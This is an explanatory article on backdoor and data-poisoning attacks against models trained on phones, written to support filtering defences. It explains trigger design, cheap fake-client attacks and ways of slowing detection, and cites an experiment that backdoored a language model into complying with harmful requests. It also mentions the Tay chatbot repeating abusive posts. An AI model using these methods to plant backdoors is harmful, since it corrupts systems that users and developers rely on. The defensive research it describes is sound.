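# Backdoors and data poisoning in models trained on phones: how the attacks work and how poisoned samples are filtered out

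## How models learn from data on phones, and what a backdoor is

Phones use machine-learning models to suggest the next word on the keyboard, transcribe speech and sort photos. A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model's answers come closer to the answers in a collection of samples. The most useful samples are often what people type, say and photograph on their phones, which most people would rather not give to a company. Federated learning, the best-known response to this problem, trains one shared model on data from many devices without giving the service provider readable access to the raw data.

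This protection makes the model less secure, because false training data is harder to spot when nobody can read it. In an attack called data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the model by planting samples in its training data. These samples can leave a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A photo classifier with a backdoor might sort thousands of pictures correctly and fail only on those that contain a particular sticker.

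### Three arrangements for training

In the simplest arrangement, the company ships a finished model and the phone goes on training its own copy for its owner. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes this as fine-tuning a global model on data stored on one device. Personalisation can also work without a neural network. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's speech recogniser built a personal grammar on each phone from the owner's contacts, search history, frequent addresses, typed vocabulary and names found in web pages the owner had read. Bad data in this arrangement harms only one person's copy, because nothing the phone learns goes back into a shared model.

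In the original form of federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current model to a selection of participating phones, known as clients. Each client briefly trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the resulting change to the parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round. Phones take part only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection, so the server has limited control over who contributes. The models are also small. Keyboard language models usually have fewer than ten million parameters, according to *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024).

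In September 2026 Google engineers reported a third arrangement, in which servers, rather than phones, compute the updates (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Each phone encrypts its training samples and uploads them. The servers then train the model inside secure enclaves (also called trusted execution environments, or TEEs), which are isolated hardware that runs approved code on data its operator cannot read.

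The privacy claim depends on what the phone does before it uploads data. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in enclaves. It then checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the exact Python program allowed to process the data and the fingerprints of the software allowed to run that program. The phone ties its upload to this policy, and the key service later gives the decryption key only to enclaves that match it, for a limited time (30 days in one example). Google's engineers receive whatever the approved program releases, which should be a model with noise added, and outsiders can read the program to check that it adds the noise. The hardware remains a weak point because current enclaves have known security limitations, as the engineers acknowledge.

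The new system also reaches more phones. When Google trained a Japanese keyboard model the old way, 38 days of training used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. The enclave system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The more important change for a defender is that all the samples are gathered in one place before training begins, so an approved program could examine them.

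Google also tested an English model on live users of Gboard, its Android keyboard, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model from the enclave system used about a third of the production model's privacy budget (0.215 against 0.641, where lower means stronger privacy) and trained in three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and how often people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

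The definition of federated learning that researchers settled on in 2019 required raw data to stay on the device, so this third arrangement would not qualify. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition based on control, in which clients decide which computations may use their data and how those computations anonymise it. Both designs fit the newer definition, but they differ in what they expose to attackers and defenders, so anyone making a claim about "federated learning" needs to specify which design they mean.

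### How one round changes the model

The textbook rule for combining updates is a weighted average. With three phones that hold n₁, n₂ and n₃ samples and send updates u₁, u₂ and u₃:

new model = old model + (n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + n₃u₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

For example, a model might have a single parameter, currently 0.50. Phone A has 10 samples and sends an update of +0.2, phone B has 30 and sends +0.1, and phone C has 60 and sends −0.1. Multiplying each update by its phone's sample count and adding the results gives 2 + 3 − 6 = −1. Dividing by the 100 samples gives −0.01, so the parameter moves to 0.49. It falls even though two of the three phones sent increases, because C has most of the data. Training a real model repeats this arithmetic for millions of parameters at once.

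Production systems often drop the weights. In the procedure that McMahan and colleagues give for Google's keyboard models, the server adds up the updates and divides by the number of clients, so a phone with 10 samples counts as much as a phone with 60. In the example the mean becomes +0.067 and the parameter rises to about 0.567. Equal weights also remove one opening for abuse, since a phone gains nothing by claiming more samples than it has. (The server then passes the average through an optimiser, which sets the size of the step and carries over some momentum from earlier rounds.)

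### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

An update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its contribution and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the example, the three weighted contributions are 2, 3 and −6. If A and B share the number 17, A and C share 5, and B and C share 40, then phone A sends 2 + 17 + 5 = 24, B sends 3 − 17 + 40 = 26, and C sends −6 − 5 − 40 = −51. No single figure reveals a phone's contribution, but the three add up to −1, the correct total. Working protocols use very large numbers and need extra steps for phones that drop out halfway.

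In 2021 Paulik and colleagues still considered secure aggregation resource-intensive enough to limit a round to hundreds of devices, and Apple's system did not use it. Apple's phones added noise to their updates and encrypted them, and an aggregation service decrypted the individual updates in memory. By 2024, according to Daly and colleagues, Google was running a more efficient protocol for Gboard with thousands of clients per round. Secure aggregation reveals only the total of the updates to the server, so the server cannot pick out an individual update that looks wrong.

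Differential privacy deals with a different leak, the one through the finished model. It limits how much one person's data can change the result. Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one device's contribution, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the results look nearly the same with or without that device. To achieve this, engineers usually clip the updates, shrinking any whose length exceeds a fixed limit to that limit, and then add random noise to the sum. With a limit of 0.15, phone A's +0.2 in the example shrinks to +0.15, and the equal-weight mean falls from 0.067 to 0.05 before any noise is added. With only three phones, noise strong enough to hide one phone's update would overwhelm the others too. A production round of 6,500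 phones can tolerate that noise because the common signal grows with the number of phones, while the noise does not.

These guarantees vary a lot in strength. The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues reports more than thirty launched Gboard language models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Leaving δ aside, one device can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at the lower end, and nearly 900,000 times as likely at the upper end. The upper bound is almost no formal guarantee, although the real influence of one phone may be far smaller. All of these figures assume that the server adds the noise correctly, which enclaves let outsiders verify.

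Clipping helps a defender whatever the value of ε, because it limits how much one hostile phone can contribute in a round. Neither technique detects poisoned samples, and many phones that send updates in the same direction can still change the model.

### Which products train this way

Gboard is the best-documented case. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first federated learning in Gboard to 2017 and its formal differential privacy guarantees to 2022. Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*, a help page for users, lists federated learning as on by default. Gboard has separate settings for "Personalize for you", which keeps its data on the device and improves recognition for the owner, and "Improve for everyone". The page also says that federated learning does not send the text users type to Google. This describes the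 older design, whereas the enclave system that Google has put into production for Gboard models uploads encrypted training data. Google also uses federated technology in its Messages app to improve Smart Reply for people who have switched on "Help improve messages".

Apple's current use of federated learning is less clear. Paulik and colleagues reported in 2021 that the company used it for its predictive keyboard and for the model that recognises a spoken wake phrase. The Google engineers behind the enclave system cite the same report for their mention of Siri and the QuickType keyboard as earlier uses, so their paper adds no evidence about the present. The Siri use was also more modest. Each phone built its own recogniser, and Apple's servers searched for good values of about 30 settings by comparing the scores that phones sent back.

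*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for an unnamed virtual assistant at Apple. The model decides which app should respond when someone asks for music without naming an app. Phones recorded what the user chose, trained the model on those records, and sent encrypted updates with noise added. In a two-week test on about 15 million devices, the assistant asked users which app they meant 15.6% less often with the new model. The training labels came from users' feedback on their own phones, so no reviewer at Apple could have checked them for planted ones.

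Apple's current statement for Siri users, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, does not mention federated learning. According to the statement, personalised speech recognition runs on the device, and Apple may keep data about requests for up to two years and use it to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition models. That fine-tuning is ordinary training on a company's servers. An Apple witness told Canadian legislators that the phone trains the keyboard for its user without the information leaving the device, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Apple also advertises that the language model behind Siri's suggestions in QuickType runs on the device, but this does not show that the model is trained there. The evidence supports training on one phone for Apple's keyboard and federated learning for an Apple assistant as of early 2025. It is unclear whether a shared keyboard model still learns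 from many iPhones.

### A backdoor in a photo classifier

Apple's Photos app already runs face and object recognition on the device. In an invented example, a photo classifier on a phone sorts pictures into albums for documents, people, food and landscapes, and the phone protects the documents album with a password. An attacker wants some photos of documents to go into the landscapes album, which has no password. He takes pictures of documents, people and food, puts a small yellow square in the corner of each, labels them all "landscape" and gets them into the training data. The square is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The target is the output the attacker wants, here "landscape". In other models the trigger can be a word, a sound or some property of the input.

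The attack works because training makes the model rely on any feature that helps it predict the label. In the planted pictures, the yellow square always appears with the label "landscape", so the model learns to use the square as a shortcut. Learning this shortcut doesn't require any change in how the model sorts pictures without a square, so it keeps sorting them as before.

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. If 100 of 10,000 training photos are planted, the rate is 1%. Suppose those 10,000 photos come from 50 phones with 200 each, and all the planted ones are on a single phone. The poisoning rate is then 1% overall and 50% on that phone, and 2% of the phones hold poisoned data. The same attack can look weak or very strong depending on which of these figures a paper reports.

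The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. To measure it, a tester takes 1,000 photos that are not landscapes, adds the square to each and counts how many the model labels "landscape". If the model labels 940 that way, the rate is 94%. The test excludes real landscapes because the model would label them "landscape" anyway. A clean model also makes mistakes. If it labels 10 of the same 1,000 photos "landscape", a successful defence can realistically lower the rate to 1%, rather than to zero.

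Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model sorts 1,840 of 2,000 ordinary photos correctly, or 92%, and a model trained without the planted photos sorts 1,846 correctly. No one would notice the difference in use. A routine accuracy test would also miss the backdoor, because the test photos don't contain the yellow square that triggers it. The test can detect cruder poisoning that only lowers accuracy, such as scrambling labels at random, because that causes errors on ordinary photos.

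Attacks also differ in what the attacker manipulates. Data poisoning corrupts a model through its training samples. The phone trains on the bad photos as instructed and sends the resulting update. Model poisoning corrupts a shared model by manipulating the update, which requires control of the client. In the three-phone example, suppose an attacker controls phone B and sends +5 instead of +0.1. Under the weighted rule, the parameter rises from 0.50 to 1.96. With equal weights and a clipping limit of 0.15, phone B can move the parameter by at most 0.05.

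Which of these is possible depends on how training is arranged. When enclaves do the training, phones send no updates to manipulate, but an attacker who controls a phone can still upload invented samples.

### Counting what a filter catches

A filter tries to find the poisoned samples and remove them before they do harm. Suppose one goes through the 10,000 training photos, 100 of them poisoned, with this result:

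| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned photos | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean photos | 200 | 9,700 | 9,900 |
| Total | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned samples that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly removes: 200 of 9,900, or about 2%. Precision is the share of removed samples that were poisoned: 90 of 290, or 31%. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean:

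F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.46

Plain accuracy is of little use here, because a filter that removes nothing at all classifies 99% of these photos correctly.

Precision and F1 also depend heavily on the fraction of samples that are poisoned. If only 10 of 10,000 photos are poisoned, the same filter, with the same detection and false positive rates, removes 9 poisoned photos and about 202 clean ones. Its precision drops from 31% to about 4%. An F1 score from an experiment with 10% poison is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment where the attacker poisons only 0.1% of the data.

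The detection rate also doesn't show whether the poisoned samples that remain are enough to install the backdoor. The filter in the table missed ten poisoned photos, which now make up about 0.1% of the remaining data. To find out whether ten are enough, the defender has to train on that data and measure the attack success rate again.

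## Who can poison the training data, and how much

Whether ten poisoned photos left in the training data matter depends partly on whether the attacker can add ten more next week. Before choosing a filter, a defender has to write down what the attacker controls, how many phones and samples he can reach, whether he also chooses the labels, how long he can keep going and what he wants the model to do. A filter that stops a prankster who sends poisoned pictures to strangers may do nothing against someone who runs his own software on 5,000 phones.

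### Malicious clients and malicious data sources

A malicious client is a phone the attacker controls, including its software and the model updates it sends. The attacker can train on invented data, or skip training and choose the update's values directly. The server sends the current model to the phone each time it selects it, so the attacker can test an attack before using it.

A malicious data source is someone who plants samples on an honest device without controlling the device. She might send a picture or a text message, or play a sound near the microphone. The phone then trains on the sample normally. She can't enlarge the phone's update, and she doesn't know whether the phone will take part in training.

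Security checks on the phone help only against malicious clients. An app can refuse to train on a phone with a modified operating system, but a phone that received a poisoned picture passes that check because its software is genuine.

Researchers have often left out the malicious data source. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) assumes that an attacker can inject data only into devices he controls, and gives this as a reason data poisoning has little success in federated learning. The assumption is false for any phone that trains on data other people send. A later survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), says that both insiders and outsiders can carry out data poisoning, but only insiders can carry out model poisoning. It also classes backdoors as an insider attack, which seems too narrow because an outsider's pictures can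 plant a backdoor if they enter training with the labels the attack needs.

*PCDM* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the attacker captures or impersonates a phone but can change only its local data, and the training code runs as intended. Every malicious client in Google's enclave system is in roughly this position, because the attacker controls only what the phone uploads.

### Where a phone gets its samples and labels

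Most training needs a label for each sample, and on a phone the two often come from different people. No one at the company labels the data. The labels come from what the owner does, or from the current model's own guesses. How much an outsider can tamper with depends on the kind of data:

| Data | Source of the sample | Usual source of the label | What an outsider can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
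| Typed text | The owner's typing | The next word the owner types | Phrases, names and slogans that people repeat |
| Photos | Camera, messaging apps, downloads | The album the owner picks, or the model's guess | The picture, and the label only indirectly |
| Voice | Microphone | The transcript the owner accepts or corrects | Any sound within earshot |
| Text messages | Anyone who has the number | The owner's "spam" or "not spam" | The message |
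| Corrections and choices | The owner's taps | The same taps | What appears on the screen, or the taps themselves if the phone is unlocked |

A keyboard model learns to predict the next word, so each word in a sentence is the label for the words before it. Anyone who can get people to type a particular sentence therefore controls both the sample and its labels, though getting people to type it is the hard part.

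With photos, the attacker's difficulty is getting the label he wants. In the yellow-square example, he needs pictures of documents labeled "landscape". If the labels come from the owner's albums, he has to get the owner to misfile the pictures, or find pictures that a careful person would file under landscapes anyway. If the labels come from the model's guesses, he can run the same app on his own phone, find documents that it already mistakes for landscapes, add the square and send those pictures.

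Corrections are easier to fake for anyone holding the phone. Ji and colleagues at Apple described a music model that learns from the app the user picks, so a few minutes with an unlocked phone would be enough to create false records. A few false records on one phone would barely change a shared model but could spoil a personal one.

An attacker can also tamper with the sensor. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (Ino, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a device that detects faults in factory machines. An accelerometer on a cooling fan measures vibration, and a small neural network learns to reproduce the normal pattern. The detector later raises an alarm when the network reproduces a vibration badly. Because a machine can have several normal modes, the detector starts a second network if the vibration changes enough during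 training.

The attackers used this last feature by playing a tone of about 2,807 Hz at the accelerometer while a healthy fan ran during training. The tone made the sensor report a slow vibration that closely matched that of a fan with a weight stuck to its blade. The detector treated this as a new normal mode and trained a second network on it. When the unbalanced fan ran later, the detector classified it as normal. An identical detector trained without the tone raised the alarm.

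The result resembles a backdoor in which the fault's vibration acts as the trigger, and the attacker never touched the software. Ultrasound also disturbed the sensor, although less strongly, so an attack might be inaudible. The researchers demonstrated this in a laboratory on one faulty fan, set the alarm threshold by hand, and didn't test a phone. Still, it shows that data can't be trusted just because they come straight from a device's sensor.

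### How many phones an attacker could control

Many experiments assume that the attacker controls a very large number of phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and defence papers up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be about 250 million phones.

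For systems that train on phones, the four researchers argue for much lower limits of at most 0.1% of clients under data poisoning and at most 0.01% under model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone. Two of the researchers worked at Google. The limits are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised phones.

The team then simulated attacks at these limits on three research datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) and Purchase (shopping records). The server took a plain average of the updates, with no defence. The paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

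| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST row may be unreliable because the figures differ later in the same paper, where the starting accuracy is 82.3% and the losses are about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning.

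To poison the data, the attackers flipped the labels of ordinary samples and gave each compromised FEMNIST client 20,000 of them, while an honest client had about 20 samples. Larger sets of flipped samples produced larger updates and did more damage. The damage became negligible when the researchers limited each attacker to 100 times the average amount of data, which they consider the most a phone could process in a round. They therefore recommend limiting how much data each client may contribute.

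Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only the loss of overall accuracy and didn't test backdoors. Backdoors leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so the table is not evidence that a model is safe from them. An attack on accuracy has to overcome what the model learns from thousands of honest phones about the same kinds of input. Honest phones rarely hold pictures with the yellow square, so their data does little to correct what the model learns about it.

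The main argument for the low limits is the cost of an attack. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, rent an existing network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to stay hidden from anti-malware software and Android's checks, and pay engineers to keep the attack working as the target app changes. Those engineers could earn money more directly by stealing logins, faking clicks on adverts or running ransomware.

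That argument is weaker for a smaller training population. Google's Japanese keyboard model, for example, drew on 35.5 million available devices. An attacker would need 3,550 phones to match 0.01% of that number, which would cost about $89,000 at $25 each. A well-funded group could afford the hardware, so the engineering and the risk of detection are the larger obstacles.

The cost argument also barely applies to malicious data sources. It is based on the cost of buying or breaking into phones, whereas sending a picture costs almost nothing. If people forward a poisoned picture widely, it could reach far more than 0.1% of phones. The main limit on the attack is then whether the picture enters training, and with what label.

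*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets higher limits, treating up to 5% of clients as realistic for data poisoning and up to 1% for model poisoning. The researchers simulated training a text-message spam filter and an Android malware detector. The attacker relabelled spam as legitimate and malware as harmless, without changing the samples. Flipping every label on 5% of phones lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points, while doing so on 20% of phones lowered the spam filter's accuracy by 9.7 points. Like the Google study, this one measured accuracy, not backdoors. The two teams' estimates of what is realistic for data poisoning differ by a factor of 50, and neither comes from observed attacks.

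### Fake phones

An attack costs much less if the attacker doesn't need real phones. One computer can run several emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes an attacker who uses a laptop to simulate Android phones in a system like Google's next-word prediction. The attacker needs no data from real users, and the server sends the current model to the emulators because it treats them as clients.

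Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compared the prices of compromised and fake clients. They assumed that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that only one hacked device in a hundred has the target app with real data in it. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must then buy control of 10,000 devices, for $10,000. Creating 100 fake clients takes only 100 devices, for $100, because the attacker can install the app himself. These prices are assumptions about devices such as traffic cameras and routers, so the ratio between them is more informative than the dollar amounts.

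Fake clients also do less damage than compromised ones, because the attacker doesn't know what honest data look like. The researchers tested both on CIFAR-10, with malicious clients making up 20% of the total. For some protection, the server took the median of the clients' values for each parameter instead of the mean. Compromised clients cost $20,000 and brought accuracy down to 10.6%, about what random guessing achieves on ten classes. Fake clients cost $251 and brought it down to 32.8%.

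A mixed attack was almost as effective as the expensive one. The attacker compromised a single real client, trained an image generator on its photos and used the synthetic pictures to prepare better updates for 249 fake clients. This cost about $250 and reduced accuracy to 13.3%. A defender who assumes that fake clients know nothing about the real data will therefore underestimate them. These attacks, too, were meant only to lower accuracy, and a 20% share is far above the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

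Whether fake clients can join depends on the product. Mozaffari and colleagues believe that Gboard and Siri have adequate protection against them, and that apps built on third-party code may not. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production system keeps them out. If that assumption were wrong, and an attacker could add fake phones to the Japanese keyboard's training population for a dollar each, it would cost about $36,000 for fake phones to make up 0.1% of it.

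A company that trains on phones should therefore require proof that each client is a genuine device running the genuine app, and should test whether an emulator can pass the check. If fake clients can join, no filter can make up for it, because the attacker can keep adding clients until enough of his samples get past it.

### How often a malicious phone takes part

Compromising a phone doesn't guarantee it a place in training, because the server selects only a small fraction of phones in each round. If a share m of all phones is malicious and the server picks n phones at random, then

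expected malicious phones = n × m

chance of none = (1 − m)ⁿ

With 1,000 phones a round and 0.01% of phones malicious, the average is 0.1 malicious phones a round. The chance of none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 0.1% malicious, the average is one a round and the chance of none is 37%. The result changes a lot with the size of the round:

| Phones per round | Chance of none at 0.01% malicious | Chance of none at 0.1% malicious |
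|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 6,500 | 52% | 0.15% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness they found partly to the many rounds in which the server picks no compromised client. Their simulations used 25 to 50 clients a round. If 0.1% of phones were compromised, a production round of 6,500 phones would almost always include at least one of them.

Larger rounds also reduce each phone's share of the average. With equal weights, one phone in 50 supplies 2% of the average, and one in 6,500 supplies 0.015%. This cancels the higher chance of including malicious phones, so over many rounds they supply the same share m of all updates whatever the size of the round. In the simulations, the size of the round made no noticeable difference to most attacks. The exception was model poisoning against a plain average, where a single selected client could ruin the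 model by sending a large enough update, which clipping prevents.

Even a small share of malicious phones can take part in many rounds over a long training run. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round uses 1,000 phones, about 190 of 2,000 rounds would include at least one malicious phone. Malicious phones may also be selected more often than honest ones, because most honest phones are available only while they charge overnight, whereas an attacker can leave his plugged in all day. If malicious phones are available four times as often, 0.01% of phones has the effect of 0.04%, and the chance that a round includes no malicious phones drops from 90% to 67%. Limiting how often each phone may take part reduces this advantage.

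Google's enclave system used all 17.8 million uploads rather than a sample. If 0.01% of them were poisoned, all 1,780 poisoned uploads would go into training unless a filter removed them first.

### A share of the data, or a fixed number of samples

All these limits are percentages, which assumes that an attacker needs more poison when there is more clean data. That assumption looks wrong for large language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing a fixed number of poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

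The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly changed when the number of clean samples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

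In the experiments on phones, by contrast, a small share of poisoned samples had little effect. The attackers' different goals probably explain much of the difference. When an attacker relabels spam as legitimate, the model also trains on correctly labelled spam, so the effect depends on the proportion of each. Bi and colleagues tested an extreme case with 40% of phones compromised. Flipping a quarter of the labels on those phones lowered the spam filter's accuracy by 0.8 points, and flipping all of them lowered it by 98.6 points. Clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so adding more clean data doesn't directly contradict what the model learns from the poisoned samples.

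The finding that 250 samples are enough to poison a model may not hold for models trained on phones. Souly and colleagues trained every model centrally, and their smallest was at least 60 times the size of a typical keyboard model. They also found that putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made each one less effective. They tentatively suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

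If that is right, how the samples are spread across phones matters a great deal in federated learning. A single phone with 250 poisoned photos contributes one update in each round it joins, and the server clips that update and averages it with thousands of others. The same 250 photos on 250 phones could influence many more rounds, though only slightly each time. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) reports that spreading the same number of samples over more attackers can make an attack more successful, although success rises faster with the number of poisoned samples than with the number of attackers.

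Differential privacy also offers only limited protection, because its guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of devices working together. With ε = 1 and ignoring δ, one phone can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely, while ten phones acting together can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. For 250 phones the formal guarantee is worthless, although the added noise may still hinder the attack in practice.

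Defenders therefore can't take a low percentage of poison as proof of safety. In Google's enclave system, 0.1% of the uploads would be 17,800, and 250 uploads would be 0.0014%. A test that starts at 1% poison could miss the attacks that matter most.

It is therefore better to state the threat in counts. For the photo classifier, a first version might assume that up to 500 honest phones each hold five planted pictures for three months, and that the attacker can't set the labels on those pictures. It might also assume that another 50 phones run the attacker's software, and that the attacker wants documents with a yellow square to end up in the landscapes album. A tester can use these numbers directly in an experiment and raise them until the defence fails.

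### Attacks outside the laboratory

The experiments on federated learning described here were simulations on research datasets. They measured how much damage an attack could do, but didn't measure how often people attempt one. The closest familiar cases involve other systems that learned from the public.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, so only part of the episode was strictly poisoning. Spam filters are more like a phone that learns from corrections. Spammers have used email accounts they control to report their own messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn from the reports.

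Neither attack required breaking into anything, because the systems accepted training data from anyone who used them. Tay's failure was obvious to everyone who read its posts. A backdoor would give no such sign, so public reports would probably miss most successful backdoors.

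## How poisoned samples are made

A photo classifier learns from pictures and their labels, so an attacker can change the picture, the label or both. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides backdoor attacks by whether the label changes. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures already in the target class and keeps their labels. Relabelling is simpler, but a filter can look for pictures that don't match their labels.

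### A patch and a changed label

The yellow square in the photo example is a patch trigger, the oldest kind. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) lit a single pixel in the corner of images of handwritten digits, changed their labels, and trained an ordinary digit classifier on a mix of these and clean images. They did this for all 90 pairs of source and target digit. Each time, the model classified more than 99.9% of the marked digits as the target digit, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

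Gu and colleagues then put a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained only on clean images. In a related model trained with the same square, some groups of neurons responded only when the trigger was present, so a filter can look for that activity as well as for wrong labels. However, Gu and colleagues controlled the whole training process and sometimes adjusted its settings to make the attack work, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do.

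Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily a defender could find the wrong labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to score how plausible the labels were on 50,000 training pictures, 100 of them poisoned with a patch and a changed label. About 20 of the 300 pictures with the lowest-scoring labels were poisoned, so a person could find about a fifth of the poison by checking 0.6% of the data. About 80 poisoned pictures would remain, and in the same paper about 75 were enough to install the backdoor.

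### Why the model learns the trigger

A classifier gives each possible label a probability. Training lowers the loss, which for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that picture's label. Suppose that somewhere in the model a feature equals 1 when the yellow square is present and 0 otherwise, and that a weight w connects this feature to the score for "landscape". In a standard classifier, each picture that has the square and the label "landscape" pushes w up in proportion to

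1 − p

For a model that already sorts photos well, p might be 0.02 for a receipt labelled "landscape". The push is then 0.98, and 25 such receipts give a total of 24.5. Pictures without the square don't affect w, because the feature is 0 for them.

If the attacker instead puts the square on 25 real landscapes, p might already be 0.95, and the total push is only 1.25. The model can recognise these pictures without the square, so training on them does little to make it learn the square.

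A real network also has to learn the feature that detects the square, but this is easy because the square is small and always looks the same. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that poisoned samples produced much larger gradients (the pushes on the model's parameters) than clean samples, especially early in training. It attributes this to the poisoned samples all pushing towards one class, while clean samples push towards many.

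This suggests that models should learn triggers early, and they often do. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. In six, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data. *DLP* (2024) also found that models learned triggers early in one dirty-label and one clean-label attack.

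When the attack is weak, models do not reliably learn the backdoor faster than the clean data. *BackdoorBench* reports some patch attacks that the model learned more slowly than the clean data, although the backdoor eventually worked well. This is probably because augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures during training, can damage a small patch. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that early learning is also unreliable when the trigger is small or the poisoning rate is low.

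An attacker can slow the learning of the backdoor by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but have correct labels. In the example, a receipt with a yellow square and the label "document" lowers w again. Guo and colleagues found that the model learned the clean data first when cover samples were used. Early learning of the backdoor is therefore a sign of a strong attack, and a defender can't count on seeing it when an attacker has planted only a few samples on each phone.

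### Blended and warped triggers

A patch is easy to see, so attackers have also spread the trigger over the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern into each picture:

poisoned picture = α × pattern + (1 − α) × original picture

With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. At that strength, a cartoon of Hello Kitty was visible as a watermark, but a pattern of random noise was hard to notice. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data and a stronger one later to activate the backdoor.

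A warped trigger bends the picture slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. The simplest version bends every poisoned picture the same way. Other attacks hide a different pattern in each picture, which defeats filters that search for one shared pattern. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Learning* that these methods hide the trigger but usually still change the label, so comparing each picture with its label can expose them.

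Simple pixel statistics are less useful. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training pictures that differed most from the average picture, but none of those were poisoned. The poisoned pictures included faces with glasses faintly blended in.

### Physical objects and natural properties

A trigger can also be an object in front of the camera. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

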